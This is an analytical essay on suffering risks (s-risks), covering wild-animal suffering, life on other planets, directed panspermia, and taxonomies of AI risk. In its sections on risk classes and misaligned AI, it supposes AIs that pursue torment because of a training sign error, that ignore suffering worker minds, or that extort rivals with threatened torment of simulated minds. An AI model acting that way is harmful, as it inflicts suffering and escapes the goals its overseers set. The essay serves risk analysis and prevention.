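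Suppose a bullfrog lays 10,000 eggs a season for three seasons, and two of the 30,000 offspring grow up. Many of the others die before they can feel anything, so suppose only one in ten becomes sentient. That still makes about 3,000 short lives in which the animal starves or is eaten. If each counts as −1, the two adult lives would have to be worth +1,500 each to make up for them. Tomasik adds in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* that adults of such species often live for only a few weeks or months, which leaves little time for enjoyment.

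The result depends heavily on guesses. If only one in 10,000 of the young became sentient before dying, there would be three early deaths for every two adult lives, and a tadpole that a fish swallows whole may not suffer for long. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive wild animal welfare*, argue that writers who rightly rejected an idyllic picture of nature have replaced it with an exaggerated, hellish one. They think the two sides can only trade intuitions until someone can measure how animals fare. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, doubts that anyone can make the necessary comparisons between species, such as how many unhappy ants are worth one happy lion.

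In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published an evolutionary model which implied that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the model. The corrected version does not settle whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

There is a better case for expecting at least some suffering wherever animals evolve. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a recent manuscript, cites evidence that punishment generally guides behaviour more effectively than reward. Natural selection on other planets might therefore favour pain too. It might equally favour pleasure in eating and mating, so this evidence doesn't settle the balance between suffering and pleasure.

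An s-risk doesn't require suffering to outweigh enjoyment, though. Browning and Veit doubt that suffering predominates in the wild, but they agree that it is widespread. The balance between suffering and enjoyment matters more for deciding whether a planet with animals is better than a barren one.

### Life that nobody has seen

Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other two classes. People have found no alien life, so there is no evidence that anything like wild-animal suffering is common in the universe. Baumann also sees little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical suffering.

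But a planet with animals and no civilisation would be very hard to detect. DiGiovanni points out that the apparent absence of alien civilisations doesn't rule out sentient beings on other planets, and the Milky Way may have billions that could support life. If one in a thousand of a billion such planets had animals that suffered as much as Earth's do, the galaxy would contain a million times the suffering of Earth's wildlife. Even if Earth were the only planet with animals in the Milky Way, one such planet in each of 50 million galaxies would be enough for an s-risk.

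Nobody knows whether these fractions are realistic. Tomasik expects most alien life to be more like bacteria or plants. Sivula notes that life may rarely begin even on Earth-like planets, and that the Great Filter may stop most life from becoming complex. If the main obstacle comes later, between animals and civilisations, animals could be common in the universe without astronomers seeing any sign of them.

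The claim that no new source will appear is also uncertain. Stars are still forming, and some red dwarfs can shine for trillions of years. If life starts by itself reasonably often, most of the animals that will ever live may not exist yet. Baumann's reasons therefore justify low confidence that natural s-risks are real, but they don't show that the suffering would be small.

### A risk of doing nothing

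If alien animals are already suffering, the "risk" in Baumann's sense is that people fail to help them. DiGiovanni likewise writes that natural s-risks could result if future civilisations don't prioritise reducing such suffering. The word "risk" fits this failure well because it is uncertain and would lie in the future.

On this reading, if a million planets have suffering animals but a civilisation could only ever help those on a thousand of them, only the suffering on those thousand planets is at risk in Baumann's sense. In a universe without civilisations, the animals would suffer just as much, but their suffering wouldn't count as a risk because nobody could have helped them. Human extinction, by contrast, would guarantee that humans never helped animals they might otherwise have helped.

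Natural risks can include failures to help, provided that "natural" describes what causes the suffering and "risk" describes what allows it to continue. According to DiGiovanni, a civilisation might not act because it does not care, has other priorities, or fears making things worse. People do little about the suffering of wild animals on Earth for the same reasons, although they do vaccinate some animals and rescue others.

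Better forecasting, perhaps with the help of AI, should reduce the fear that intervening will make things worse. Indifference might also decline if people ignore wild animals' suffering mainly because they can't prevent it. The wish to leave nature undisturbed could last longer, because better technology doesn't change it.

### Three planets

The earlier comparison between an untouched planet and one that humans seeded with life shows where natural suffering ends and incidental suffering begins. It leaves out a neglected planet, where life arose by itself but visitors who could easily help decide not to. Suppose the same kinds of animals starve in the same numbers on all three planets.

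| Planet | Who caused there to be animals? | Who could help? | Class, if there are enough such planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Nobody | Nobody | Natural |
| Seeded | The humans who introduced life | Perhaps their descendants | Incidental |
| Neglected | Nobody | The visitors | Natural |

The untouched and seeded planets differ in causation, because the seeded planet would have no animals if humans had left it alone. The untouched and neglected planets have the same causal history until the visitors arrive, but they differ in responsibility, because only on the neglected planet could someone be at fault for letting the suffering go on.

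Humans could seed a planet with life by terraforming it and bringing animals, or by directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to a lifeless planet and leaving them to evolve. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, reports a proposal for a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores that could survive millions of years in transit. After the spores arrived, animals that feel pain might take billions of years to evolve.

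The senders would still have caused its pain. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that suffering on such a planet is predictable, because evolution favours scarcity and conflict, and that people who create sentient beings owe them a reasonable chance of flourishing. Suffering can be incidental even if nobody foresees it. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, tiny animals that tolerate extreme conditions, crashed on the Moon. They could not have thrived there, but Horta and Rozas warn that nobody can completely sterilise a spacecraft, and that stray bacteria might survive elsewhere and eventually evolve into sentient animals. Those animals' suffering would be incidental, though it would count as natural if the same bacteria had travelled on a rock that an asteroid impact knocked off Earth.

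### Doing and allowing

Philosophers would say that the people who seed a planet do harm and the visitors who refuse to help allow it. Many people think doing harm is worse. DiGiovanni suggests that this view may keep concern for wild animals low, because humans usually don't cause the animals' suffering and may not feel responsible for it.

Killing an animal is also different from declining to create one, even if both leave fewer animals in the world. This distinction answers a common objection to people who oppose seeding planets. According to the objection, if wild lives are so bad that nobody should create more of them, people should also wipe out the wildlife on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* replies that someone can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. The distinction does not excuse the visitors to the neglected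 planet, who could help the animals without killing any.

Some cases are hard to classify as either doing or allowing. Suppose a civilisation deflects an asteroid that would have killed all the animals on a distant planet. Later generations of those animals would not exist without the deflection, so the two-question test, applied literally, classes their suffering as incidental. Yet most people would probably say that the civilisation had let nature take its course. Or suppose that some settlers send vaccines to the animals, and others who want the planet to stay wild shoot the vaccines down. The disease is natural, but the second group is doing more than failing to help. The distant descendants of people who seeded a planet are in much the same moral position as the visitors to the neglected planet, but the suffering they ignore belongs to a different class.

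The line is good enough for sorting suffering by its cause, if we accept a few arbitrary decisions, but not for judging which suffering matters more. Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that all life will die out painlessly after her death, and she could save some of it with a fair amount of effort but chooses not to. Sivula thinks most people would judge this wrong, and uses the example to support spreading life. The example also bears on the neglected planet, because the last person, like the visitors, only allows something to happen. Anyone who condemns her for letting life end needs some further reason to excuse visitors who let suffering continue. A utilitarian would see no intrinsic moral difference between doing and allowing harm. Even people who see a large one can hold that the visitors should help if it takes little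 sacrifice.

### Whether to spread life

The chemist Michael Mautner, an early advocate of directed panspermia, claimed that "we have a moral obligation to plan for the propagation of life", as Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010) reports. Sivula gives the strongest version of this case, arguing that life may be valuable in itself and rare in the galaxy, that it could far outlast Earth if it spread elsewhere, and that humanity may die out before it can spread it. But the project might also multiply suffering enormously, so Sivula concludes that humanity should wait until research has answered some of the open questions.

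In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) call for a temporary moratorium for similar reasons, although their values differ. Sandberg explains in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that one of them leans towards biocentrism, which values life as such, and the other towards welfarism, which values how living beings feel.

For a biocentrist, waiting reduces the project's expected value. Soryl and Sandberg calculate that the expansion of the universe puts three more galaxies out of reach every year, with about a billion potentially habitable planets. But if 50 million galaxies are within reach, a century's delay loses only 300 of them, or 0.0006%. The risk that humanity won't survive the century matters far more. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that this risk is one in six, which would reduce the project's expected value to a biocentrist by about a sixth. Someone worried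 about suffering can reply that humanity could wait and still start the project later, but couldn't undo the spread of life across a planet.

### The space-settlement trade-off

Only a civilisation that can travel between the stars could relieve natural suffering on other planets. Such efforts, which Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", might distribute vaccines and contraceptives, or spread genes that improve animals' welfare. But the same civilisation could take wildlife to barren planets, run suffering subroutines or use threats of torment against its rivals. Making it more likely that humans settle space might therefore reduce natural s-risks but increase incidental and agential ones.

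Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. More planets may be able to support life than already have it. People also know that some of Earth's animals are sentient, while alien life may not be. Sending a capsule of microbes is also easier than managing an ecosystem.

Tomasik expects settlement to increase suffering even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and the settlers were determined to help them, because of how much energy computation could use. A planet receives only a tiny part of its star's light, about one part in two billion in Earth's case. Suppose settlers ended all the suffering on such a planet and used the star's full output for computation. If the computation involved just a billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the wildlife had, it would create twice as much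 suffering as the settlers had ended. Tomasik's expectation depends on civilisations using vast amounts of computation and failing to keep it almost free of suffering.

Settlers might not spread much wildlife by terraforming. Tomasik expects digital intelligence, which wouldn't need a terraformed planet, to arrive long before anyone could finish terraforming one. A commenter on *wild animal welfare in the far future* thinks people would find it easier to build habitats in space than to terraform planets. Tomasik considers directed panspermia the bigger danger in the long term.

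The comparison changes if aliens would otherwise settle the same region. Tomasik supposes that settlement guided by humane values would score −0.5 for suffering, and settlement by aliens or by an uncontrolled AI −1. If settlement from Earth had a 50% chance of being guided by humane values, its expected score would be −0.75. Settling first would then reduce expected suffering only if the chance of aliens coming later were above 75%, and Tomasik finds a chance that high hard to believe.

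DiGiovanni concludes that the most robust way to reduce natural s-risks is to make future people more willing to help alien animals if they settle space, without making settlement more likely. Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering have little chance of stopping settlement, and would do better to offer to cooperate with its supporters in return for safeguards, such as a commitment not to spread wildlife.

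## How the classes cut across misuse, accident and structural risk

AI policy researchers usually sort risks by source. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe the prevailing division into misuse and accident, and argue for adding structural risk. Misuse means that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. A risk is structural if AI changes the incentives people face, or if existing incentives push people to build or use AI dangerously.

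Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example of a structural risk is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to a war that few of them wanted. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. A less malicious user could prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer could prevent an accident, but in many structural cases changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

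The division into misuse, accident and structural risk sorts risks by whether the problem began with people, machines or incentives. The division into agential, incidental and natural s-risks sorts them by how the suffering relates to the aims of whoever produces it. The two classifications can depend on the intentions of different agents. Suppose a sign error in training gives an AI the goal of causing suffering. The risk is an accident because the engineers meant no harm, but the s-risk is agential because the AI aims at the suffering. Incidental suffering also need not be an accident, since hens suffer as a side effect of battery cages that work as farmers intend.

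### One case for each combination

The table gives an example for each combination of class and source. Brackets mark cases where AI lets suffering continue but does not cause it.

| | Misuse | Accident | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agential | A dictator uses AI to punish his opponents without end | A sign error in training gives an AI the goal of causing torment | AIs loyal to rival owners threaten each other and carry out the threats |
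| Incidental | A games studio knowingly uses sentient characters because they are cheap | Failed training leaves an AI indifferent to suffering, and it builds worker minds that suffer | Firms that run unhappy emulations outcompete kinder firms |
| Natural | (Settlers use AI weapons to stop others from helping alien animals) | (An AI sent to help alien animals fails to recognise that they suffer) | (Rival settlers cannot spare the resources to help alien animals) |

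The games studio counts as misuse because Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use, which does not require malice. The column therefore depends on a moral judgment. In a society where every studio used sentient characters and hardly anyone objected, most people who saw a problem would probably blame the market, but the suffering would still be incidental.

The emulation economy is the clearest structural case. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a million anxious emulations, and a kind owner takes over one firm. That spares a million minds out of a billion, or 0.1%, and the firm may then become less competitive. A rule that bound every firm would spare far more. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries have no common authority to impose such rules on them, though they have sometimes agreed to rules themselves, as in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

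Threats between AIs fit the structural column less neatly. If there are only two AIs, visibly committing one of them to refuse threats could be enough to deter the other. The problem becomes structural when thousands of AIs deal with one another and cannot tell which of them will give in, because one AI's restraint then makes little difference to the rest.

The natural row is nearly empty because the columns describe ways that AI or its users cause harm. Animals that starve on a planet nobody has visited are not victims of misuse, an accident or an arms race. If an AI caused such suffering, for example by mistakenly seeding a planet with life, the risk would move to the incidental row. The bracketed cases belong in the natural row only if "risk" includes the risk that nobody helps.

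Knowing both the row and the column helps in choosing a remedy. More careful training could prevent both the sign error and the indifferent AI. But if training fails, having workers that feel no pain and need few resources would help only against the indifferent AI.

### The same threat from three sources

A harm can stay in the same class whether it comes from misuse, an accident or structural causes. Suppose an AI threatens to torment a million simulated minds unless a rival hands over some resources, the rival refuses, and the AI carries out the threat. The harm is agential because the AI uses the suffering as a means. Which of the three causes applies depends on what the AI's owner did.

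An AI's threat is misuse if its owner ordered it and an accident if its owner had forbidden such threats. The risk is structural if the owners on both sides dislike these threats but permit them because an AI that never makes any loses out to AIs that do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe similar pressure in the military. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

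Real disasters often have several sources. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash purely an accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but these pressures would have remained.

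Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend the structural perspective as a complement to the other two, which tend to consider only the last step in a chain of causes. A sign error could arise in a similar way to the Uber crash. If a laboratory skipped an independent check of its training code because a rival was about to release a stronger model, the resulting error would be both an accident and a product of competition. The table places each example in the column that fits the story as told there, but more detail could move it to another column or put it in two.

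Some cases don't fit well under misuse, accident or structural risk. One is Gloor's example of an AI that cares only about humans and lets its worker programs suffer. If the AI has exactly the goals its makers intended, it has not malfunctioned. If they never considered that programs might suffer, it would be odd to call their conduct misuse, and they may have had no competitors to hurry them. The failure comes from a gap in their moral views. The case is easy to place in Baumann's classes as an incidental risk, because the suffering is a side effect whatever the makers were thinking.

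### Misaligned AI as a source of several classes

Misaligned AI is a source of s-risks, and a single misaligned AI could produce more than one class of them. The suffering in a paperclip maximiser's worker minds and simulations would be incidental, but the same AI could also cause agential suffering to extort a compassionate rival, or out of spite acquired in training.

A misaligned AI could either allow natural suffering to continue or end it. It would have no reason to help animals on a distant planet, so it might leave them to starve for as long as the planet was not worth mining. If it did mine the planet, it would probably kill them all, which would prevent the suffering of later generations. Estimating how misaligned AI affects s-risks overall requires adding up these effects as well as forecasting how likely misalignment is.

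Misalignment can have different sources. Engineers might make a mistake, a saboteur might secretly change the AI's goal, or a race between companies might leave too little time for tests. These sources call for different precautions, even if the resulting AI and the suffering it causes are the same.

DiGiovanni concludes that solving alignment, in the sense of getting AI systems to do what people intend, seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. Alignment would prevent most of the cases in the table's accident column, but not the cases of the dictator or the exchanged threats, because those AIs already do what their owners want. It isn't necessary either, since a misaligned AI might do all its work with machines that feel nothing.

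### Outcomes a superintelligence could prevent or cause

Sotala and Gloor divide suffering outcomes differently, by whether a superintelligence could prevent them or might cause them. They argue that a superintelligence could prevent almost anything if it became a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Whether it would prevent suffering depends on its values.

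| Part a superintelligence plays | Outcomes that Sotala and Gloor discuss | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Could prevent | Competition that makes emulations miserable | Incidental |
| Could prevent | Technologies that enable cruelty, such as endless punishment | Mostly agential |
| Might cause | Suffering subroutines | Incidental |
| Might cause | Mind crime | Incidental, or agential if the AI uses it for extortion |
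| Might cause | Flawed versions of human values | Either, depending on the flaw |

Incidental and agential outcomes appear on both sides of Sotala and Gloor's division. They say the preventable outcomes "occur naturally", but they mean that these could happen without a superintelligence. None of their examples is natural in Baumann's sense. Suffering wildlife on other planets would fit among the preventable outcomes, though Sotala and Gloor mention wild animals only as something an AI might simulate.

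If a rich sadist torments simulated minds in a world without a superintelligence, the suffering is agential, and a superintelligence could have prevented it. The suffering is still agential, and just as bad for his victims, if a superintelligence helped to cause it by giving him a galaxy and promising not to interfere.

Separating the suffering a superintelligence might cause from the suffering it might prevent is most useful for deciding whether to build one at all. A future without a superintelligence could still contain miserable emulations and endless punishment. Someone who considered only what a superintelligence might cause would overlook this and conclude that the safest course was never to build one. Sotala and Gloor therefore favour general work on alignment, because they expect an aligned superintelligence to avoid causing astronomical suffering and to stop others from causing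 it.

### What counts as intentional in the MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the largest collection of AI risks, includes a category for intent but defines it differently from Baumann. It gathered 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications, and the 2026 journal version has 1,725 risks from 74 sources. The repository sorts each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI causes it), intent, and timing (before or after deployment), with an "other" category under each heading for unclear or mixed cases.

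Slattery and colleagues adapted their scheme from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classified dangerous AI by whether it became dangerous on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment or independently. They separated who causes the harm from whether it is intentional, which makes their scheme easier to compare with the classes of s-risk.

In the repository, a risk is intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. The project's current web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the same definitions. Read literally, they make foreseen suffering intentional even if nobody wants it. A farmer expects caged hens to suffer, so the harm is intentional in the repository's sense, while Baumann would call it a side effect.

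| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing | Class of s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator's endless punishments | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Agential |
| A sign error, described as the engineers' mistake | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment | Agential |
| The same error, described by what the AI then does | AI | Intentional | After deployment | Agential |
| An AI's workers, which it knows are suffering | AI | Intentional | After deployment | Incidental |
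| An AI's subroutines, which nobody knows can suffer | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | Incidental |

Both classes of s-risk therefore include intentional and unintentional cases. The sign error can count as either, because the engineers did not expect the torment but the AI does.

Slattery and colleagues' explanation of their definitions makes foreseen side effects harder to classify. They write that unintentional risks "reflect unintended consequences", and give the example of an AI that picks up biases from incomplete training data. The suffering of caged hens is expected but unintended, so it fits their definition of intentional risks and their explanation of unintentional ones. Neither of their examples involves a harm that somebody foresees and accepts, since the biased AI surprises its makers and the AI programmed to deceive people does what its maker wants.

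How a risk is coded depends on how its original author described it. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it and tried not to infer anyone's intent. If an author writes that an AI "does not care" about its workers' pain but doesn't say whether the AI expects that pain, a coder might reasonably choose "other". The database therefore can't show how many of its risks would be agential or incidental. The most common combination is intentional harm by humans after deployment, with 18% of risks, followed by unintentional harm by AI after deployment, with 15%. Only 5% are intentional harms by an AI after deployment, the combination that fits an AI with a reversed goal. These shares reflect how often people have written about each kind of risk, so they don't show how likely it is.

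The repository also sorts risks by subject, into 24 subdomains. The subdomain "AI welfare and rights" concerns the treatment of AI systems that may be sentient. It accounts for less than 1% of the risks in the 2024 paper and appears in 3% of the documents, or about two of the 65. Slattery and colleagues list it as underexplored. It belongs to a domain called "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", although mistreating a sentient AI need not involve any failure by that AI. Threats between AIs would fit a different subdomain, "multi-agent risks", and a dictator's use of AI would fit one of the subdomains for malicious actors. No subdomain description mentions animals.

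### S-risks in other current taxonomies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent official survey, has no heading for s-risks or AI welfare. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which correspond roughly to misuse, accident and structural risk. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, malfunctions include loss of control, and the systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

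"Malicious use" is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's misuse. The studio with sentient characters is not malicious and its software has not malfunctioned, so its case can only go under systemic risks, which is a poor fit if just one studio is involved. Bengio and colleagues have no heading for s-risks, but this does not reflect a judgement about how likely s-risks are. They set out to summarise for policymakers the scientific evidence on risks at the frontier of present capabilities, and this year they also dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which are widely accepted as real risks.

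Other taxonomies come closer to Baumann's distinctions without including s-risks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only futures in which everyone dies. It describes TASRA, an earlier scheme by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that sorts AI risks by whether anyone intends harm. TASRA separates "willful indifference" from weaponisation by criminals or states, much as Baumann separates incidental from agential risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions another scheme that sorts global catastrophic risks partly by agency. Its categories are human agency, AI agency, both, many agents and no agency, and the last is the nearest equivalent to the natural class.

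Even researchers who set out to measure risks to AI welfare have had trouble assessing them alongside other risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 subdomains over several rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated severity in ten areas of harm, such as deaths and financial losses, none of which covered harm to AI systems. For AI welfare, the instructions told them to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI where appropriate. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk's importance. When assigning responsibility, some experts considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures.

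Even if the survey had counted AI systems as victims, it could not have measured s-risks. The top level of its severity scale begins at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so a disaster that killed two million people and the torment of 10^25 minds would both score 5 out of 5. The survey also covered only the five years to 2030, and most s-risk scenarios would take much longer.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, does include s-risks in its taxonomy. It classifies risks separately by cause (misuse, misalignment or systemic effects) and by severity (from harm to individuals up to existential catastrophe). S-risks appear in an "optional note" in the part about severity. This is a sensible place for them because they could have any of the three causes.

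Grey and Segerie's treatment of s-risks is still incomplete. They reproduce Bostrom's grid of scope and severity but explain it only as far as "crushing", leaving out the hellish column. All the examples in their note are incidental, such as digital slavery and simulations of evolution. They discuss indifference elsewhere, as a "risk amplifier" that leads companies to accept known dangers for profit, but do not connect it with s-risks. Their note also omits sadism, revenge and threats, so a student relying on it would not learn that anyone might cause astronomical suffering on purpose.

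## How likely each class is and which weighs most

Baumann ranks natural risks last but does not rank the other two classes, and considers the distribution of expected future suffering an open question. A ranking has to combine the probability of an outcome, how much suffering it would involve and how much anyone can do to prevent it. The invented figures below show how a different class can come first on each measure.

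| Class | Probability | Suffering if it happens | Expected suffering | Share an effort could prevent | Suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.00002 |
| Incidental | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Agential | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |

In this table, natural risks are the most probable and agential risks involve the most expected suffering, but a given amount of effort does the most good against incidental risks. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about the seriousness of s-risks are often thinking of different columns.

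### Many routes to one outcome

Althaus and Gloor argue that even if every scenario is improbable, the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high. A powerful agent without compassion would cause suffering if that made even one of its goals easier to reach. If there are ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). Althaus and Gloor add that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities, and sometimes even judge "one of these ten" to be less likely than a single item on the list.

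The routes to an s-risk are not independent, however. Suffering subroutines, mind crime and threats against simulated people all require software that can suffer, and most routes also require somebody to settle space. In the next table, each route still has an overall probability of 1%, but all ten depend on the same premises.

| Chance that the shared premises are true | Chance of each route if they are | Chance of at least one route |
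|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 4% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

If digital sentience and space settlement are independent and each has a 50% chance, there is a 25% chance that both premises hold. The total then falls only from 9.6% to 8.4%. Dependence on shared premises seriously weakens the argument only when those premises are improbable.

A more likely mistake is to forget the premises when estimating the routes. Somebody might picture a future full of digital minds, give each route a 1% chance in that future, and report 9.6% as the overall risk. If such a future has a 25% chance of happening, the overall risk is 2.4%. The list of routes is also easy to lengthen. Simulations for psychology, economics and research on aliens could count as one route or three, but splitting a route into three doesn't triple its probability.

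Althaus made a companion argument about good futures in an online discussion of Daniel's talk in 2017. A utopia has to avoid pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and much else, whereas a single failure can be enough for a dystopia. If five independent conditions each had an 80% chance of being met, all five would be met only 33% of the time. But Althaus granted that a well-aligned AI might meet all the conditions at once, so they aren't independent either. Many routes to unintended suffering also have a counterpart that leads to happiness. For example, Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that an indifferent AI might create happy subroutines too.

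### How s-risks compare with extinction

Daniel claimed in the 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, because they require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect. Those people take superintelligence seriously, and most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. Daniel attributed the feeling that s-risks are absurd partly to the lack of a precedent, since people judge probabilities by how easily they can recall an example. Daniel also said that the probability of s-risks isn't minute, so the argument isn't a version of Pascal's wager, in which hell is so bad that even a minute chance of it should govern a person's life.

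Two outcomes that need the same technology can still differ widely in likelihood. An AI that kills everyone causes an s-risk only if it also creates vast numbers of suffering minds. If the chance of extinction from AI were 5% and one in five such AIs did this, the chance of an s-risk by this route would be 1%. Futures in which humans survive would add to that figure, because they could also contain suffering subroutines or cruel rulers.

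In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, partly because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. It also thinks the future may well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, simply because there may be many more individuals. Someone could accept both this estimate and Daniel's claim, because they are mostly about different outcomes. A mostly happy galaxy with a miserable minority counts as an s-risk under the historical definition, but it need not be worse than extinction.

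The disagreement is about substance as well as wording. DiGiovanni, who works on reducing s-risks, also considers the worst of them much less likely than extinction. He mentions the lack of direct evidence for s-risks and the fact that most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The reply is that such agents may still cause suffering in pursuit of their goals, as with factory farming.

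Few of these judgments include numbers. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, guessed in the 2017 discussion that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than x-risks.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel, 2017 | S-risks | Not much less likely than extinction from AI |
| Christiano, 2017 | S-risks | About 100 times less likely than x-risks |
| Tomasik, 2019 | A future that is bad on balance | At least 40% |
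| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Outcomes worse than extinction | Much less likely than extinction |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction |

To turn these comparisons into percentages, we need an estimate of the risk from AI. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years at a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, according to a Wikipedia article hosted by PrivacyTools. Dividing the median by 100, as Christiano's guess suggests, gives 0.05%. If "not much less likely" means half as likely, Daniel's claim gives 2.5%, 50 times as high.

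The starting figure is very uncertain too. In Aird's 2020 database of existential risk estimates, those for AI range from James Fodor's 0.05% for one particular pathway to Buck Shlegeris's 50%. Ord's estimate is about 10% by 2120. Aird warns that the estimators had often seen one another's figures, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Christiano called his own entry of 10% "kind of a random number". In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he also distinguished dying from having a bad future, and saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction. A figure for extinction alone could therefore be the wrong baseline for s-risks in which humans survive.

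More recent forecasts cover only parts of the problem. In a 2025 survey, for example, Caviola and Saad asked about the overall welfare of digital minds, but not about the probability of suffering on an astronomical scale.

### A thousandfold handicap

Christiano gave this figure while objecting to another participant's argument that everyone should work on s-risks, because an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an x-risk without being a million times less likely. Christiano agreed that a ratio of a million to one would justify this, but doubted the ratio. S-risks seemed to Christiano about 100 times less likely than x-risks and perhaps ten times harder to address with the direct measures then available.

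If *R* is how many times worse an s-risk is, work on s-risks does more good per unit of effort when

(1/100) × (1/10) × *R* > 1,

so *R* must exceed 1,000. A ratio of a million would clear this threshold a thousand times over. A ratio of 100 would fall short by a factor of ten.

Christiano's doubt about the figure of a million concerns how to average over moral views. For example, someone might give a 50% chance each to two views, one on which an s-risk is two million times worse than extinction and one on which the two are equally bad.

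| | Badness of an s-risk, if extinction is 1 | Badness of extinction, if an s-risk is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First view | 2,000,000 | 0.0000005 |
| Second view | 1 | 1 |
| Average | About 1,000,000 | About 0.5 |

An s-risk is on average a million times worse than extinction in the middle column but only twice as bad in the right-hand column, even though the person's beliefs are the same and only the unit has changed. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether someone meets the threshold of 1,000, and there is no agreed method for comparing units across moral theories. This doesn't show that the true ratio is small, but it removes an easy argument that it must be enormous.

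The tenfold figure for prevention is also a guess, and it describes the options in 2017. Making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion was the best direct measure Christiano could think of. He considered it less urgent than alignment, because people could still work on extortion after solving alignment. He thought research to understand s-risks looked much better than any direct measure, and worth some investment even for people who give suffering no special weight. Such research could find better measures and so reduce prevention's tenfold disadvantage.

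However, 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, so easy opportunities may remain. Althaus and Gloor think steering away from the worst outcomes could be easier than creating a utopia, which they compare to hitting a bull's-eye. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only parts of the control problem. But DiGiovanni also warns that the small number of specialists may understate how much relevant work is being done. For example, many people already work to reduce political polarisation for other reasons, and this may help prevent s-risks.

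### Suffering by design

Christiano also held that even a negative utilitarian, who aims solely to reduce suffering, should care only about "optimized suffering". This is suffering from an arrangement of resources that produces as much of it as possible. Christiano thought conflict was the only plausible source among the scenarios in Daniel's talk, but that causes nobody had identified were also plausible.

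The comparison depends on how much suffering each outcome produces from the same resources. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI spends 1% of its resources on workers that happen to suffer, and a 0.01% chance that it spends 1% on causing suffering deliberately. The incidental outcome is 1,000 times as likely. If deliberate suffering is 1,000 times as great for the same energy, the two outcomes contribute equally to expected suffering. If it is a million times as great, the deliberate outcome contributes 1,000 times as much as the incidental one.

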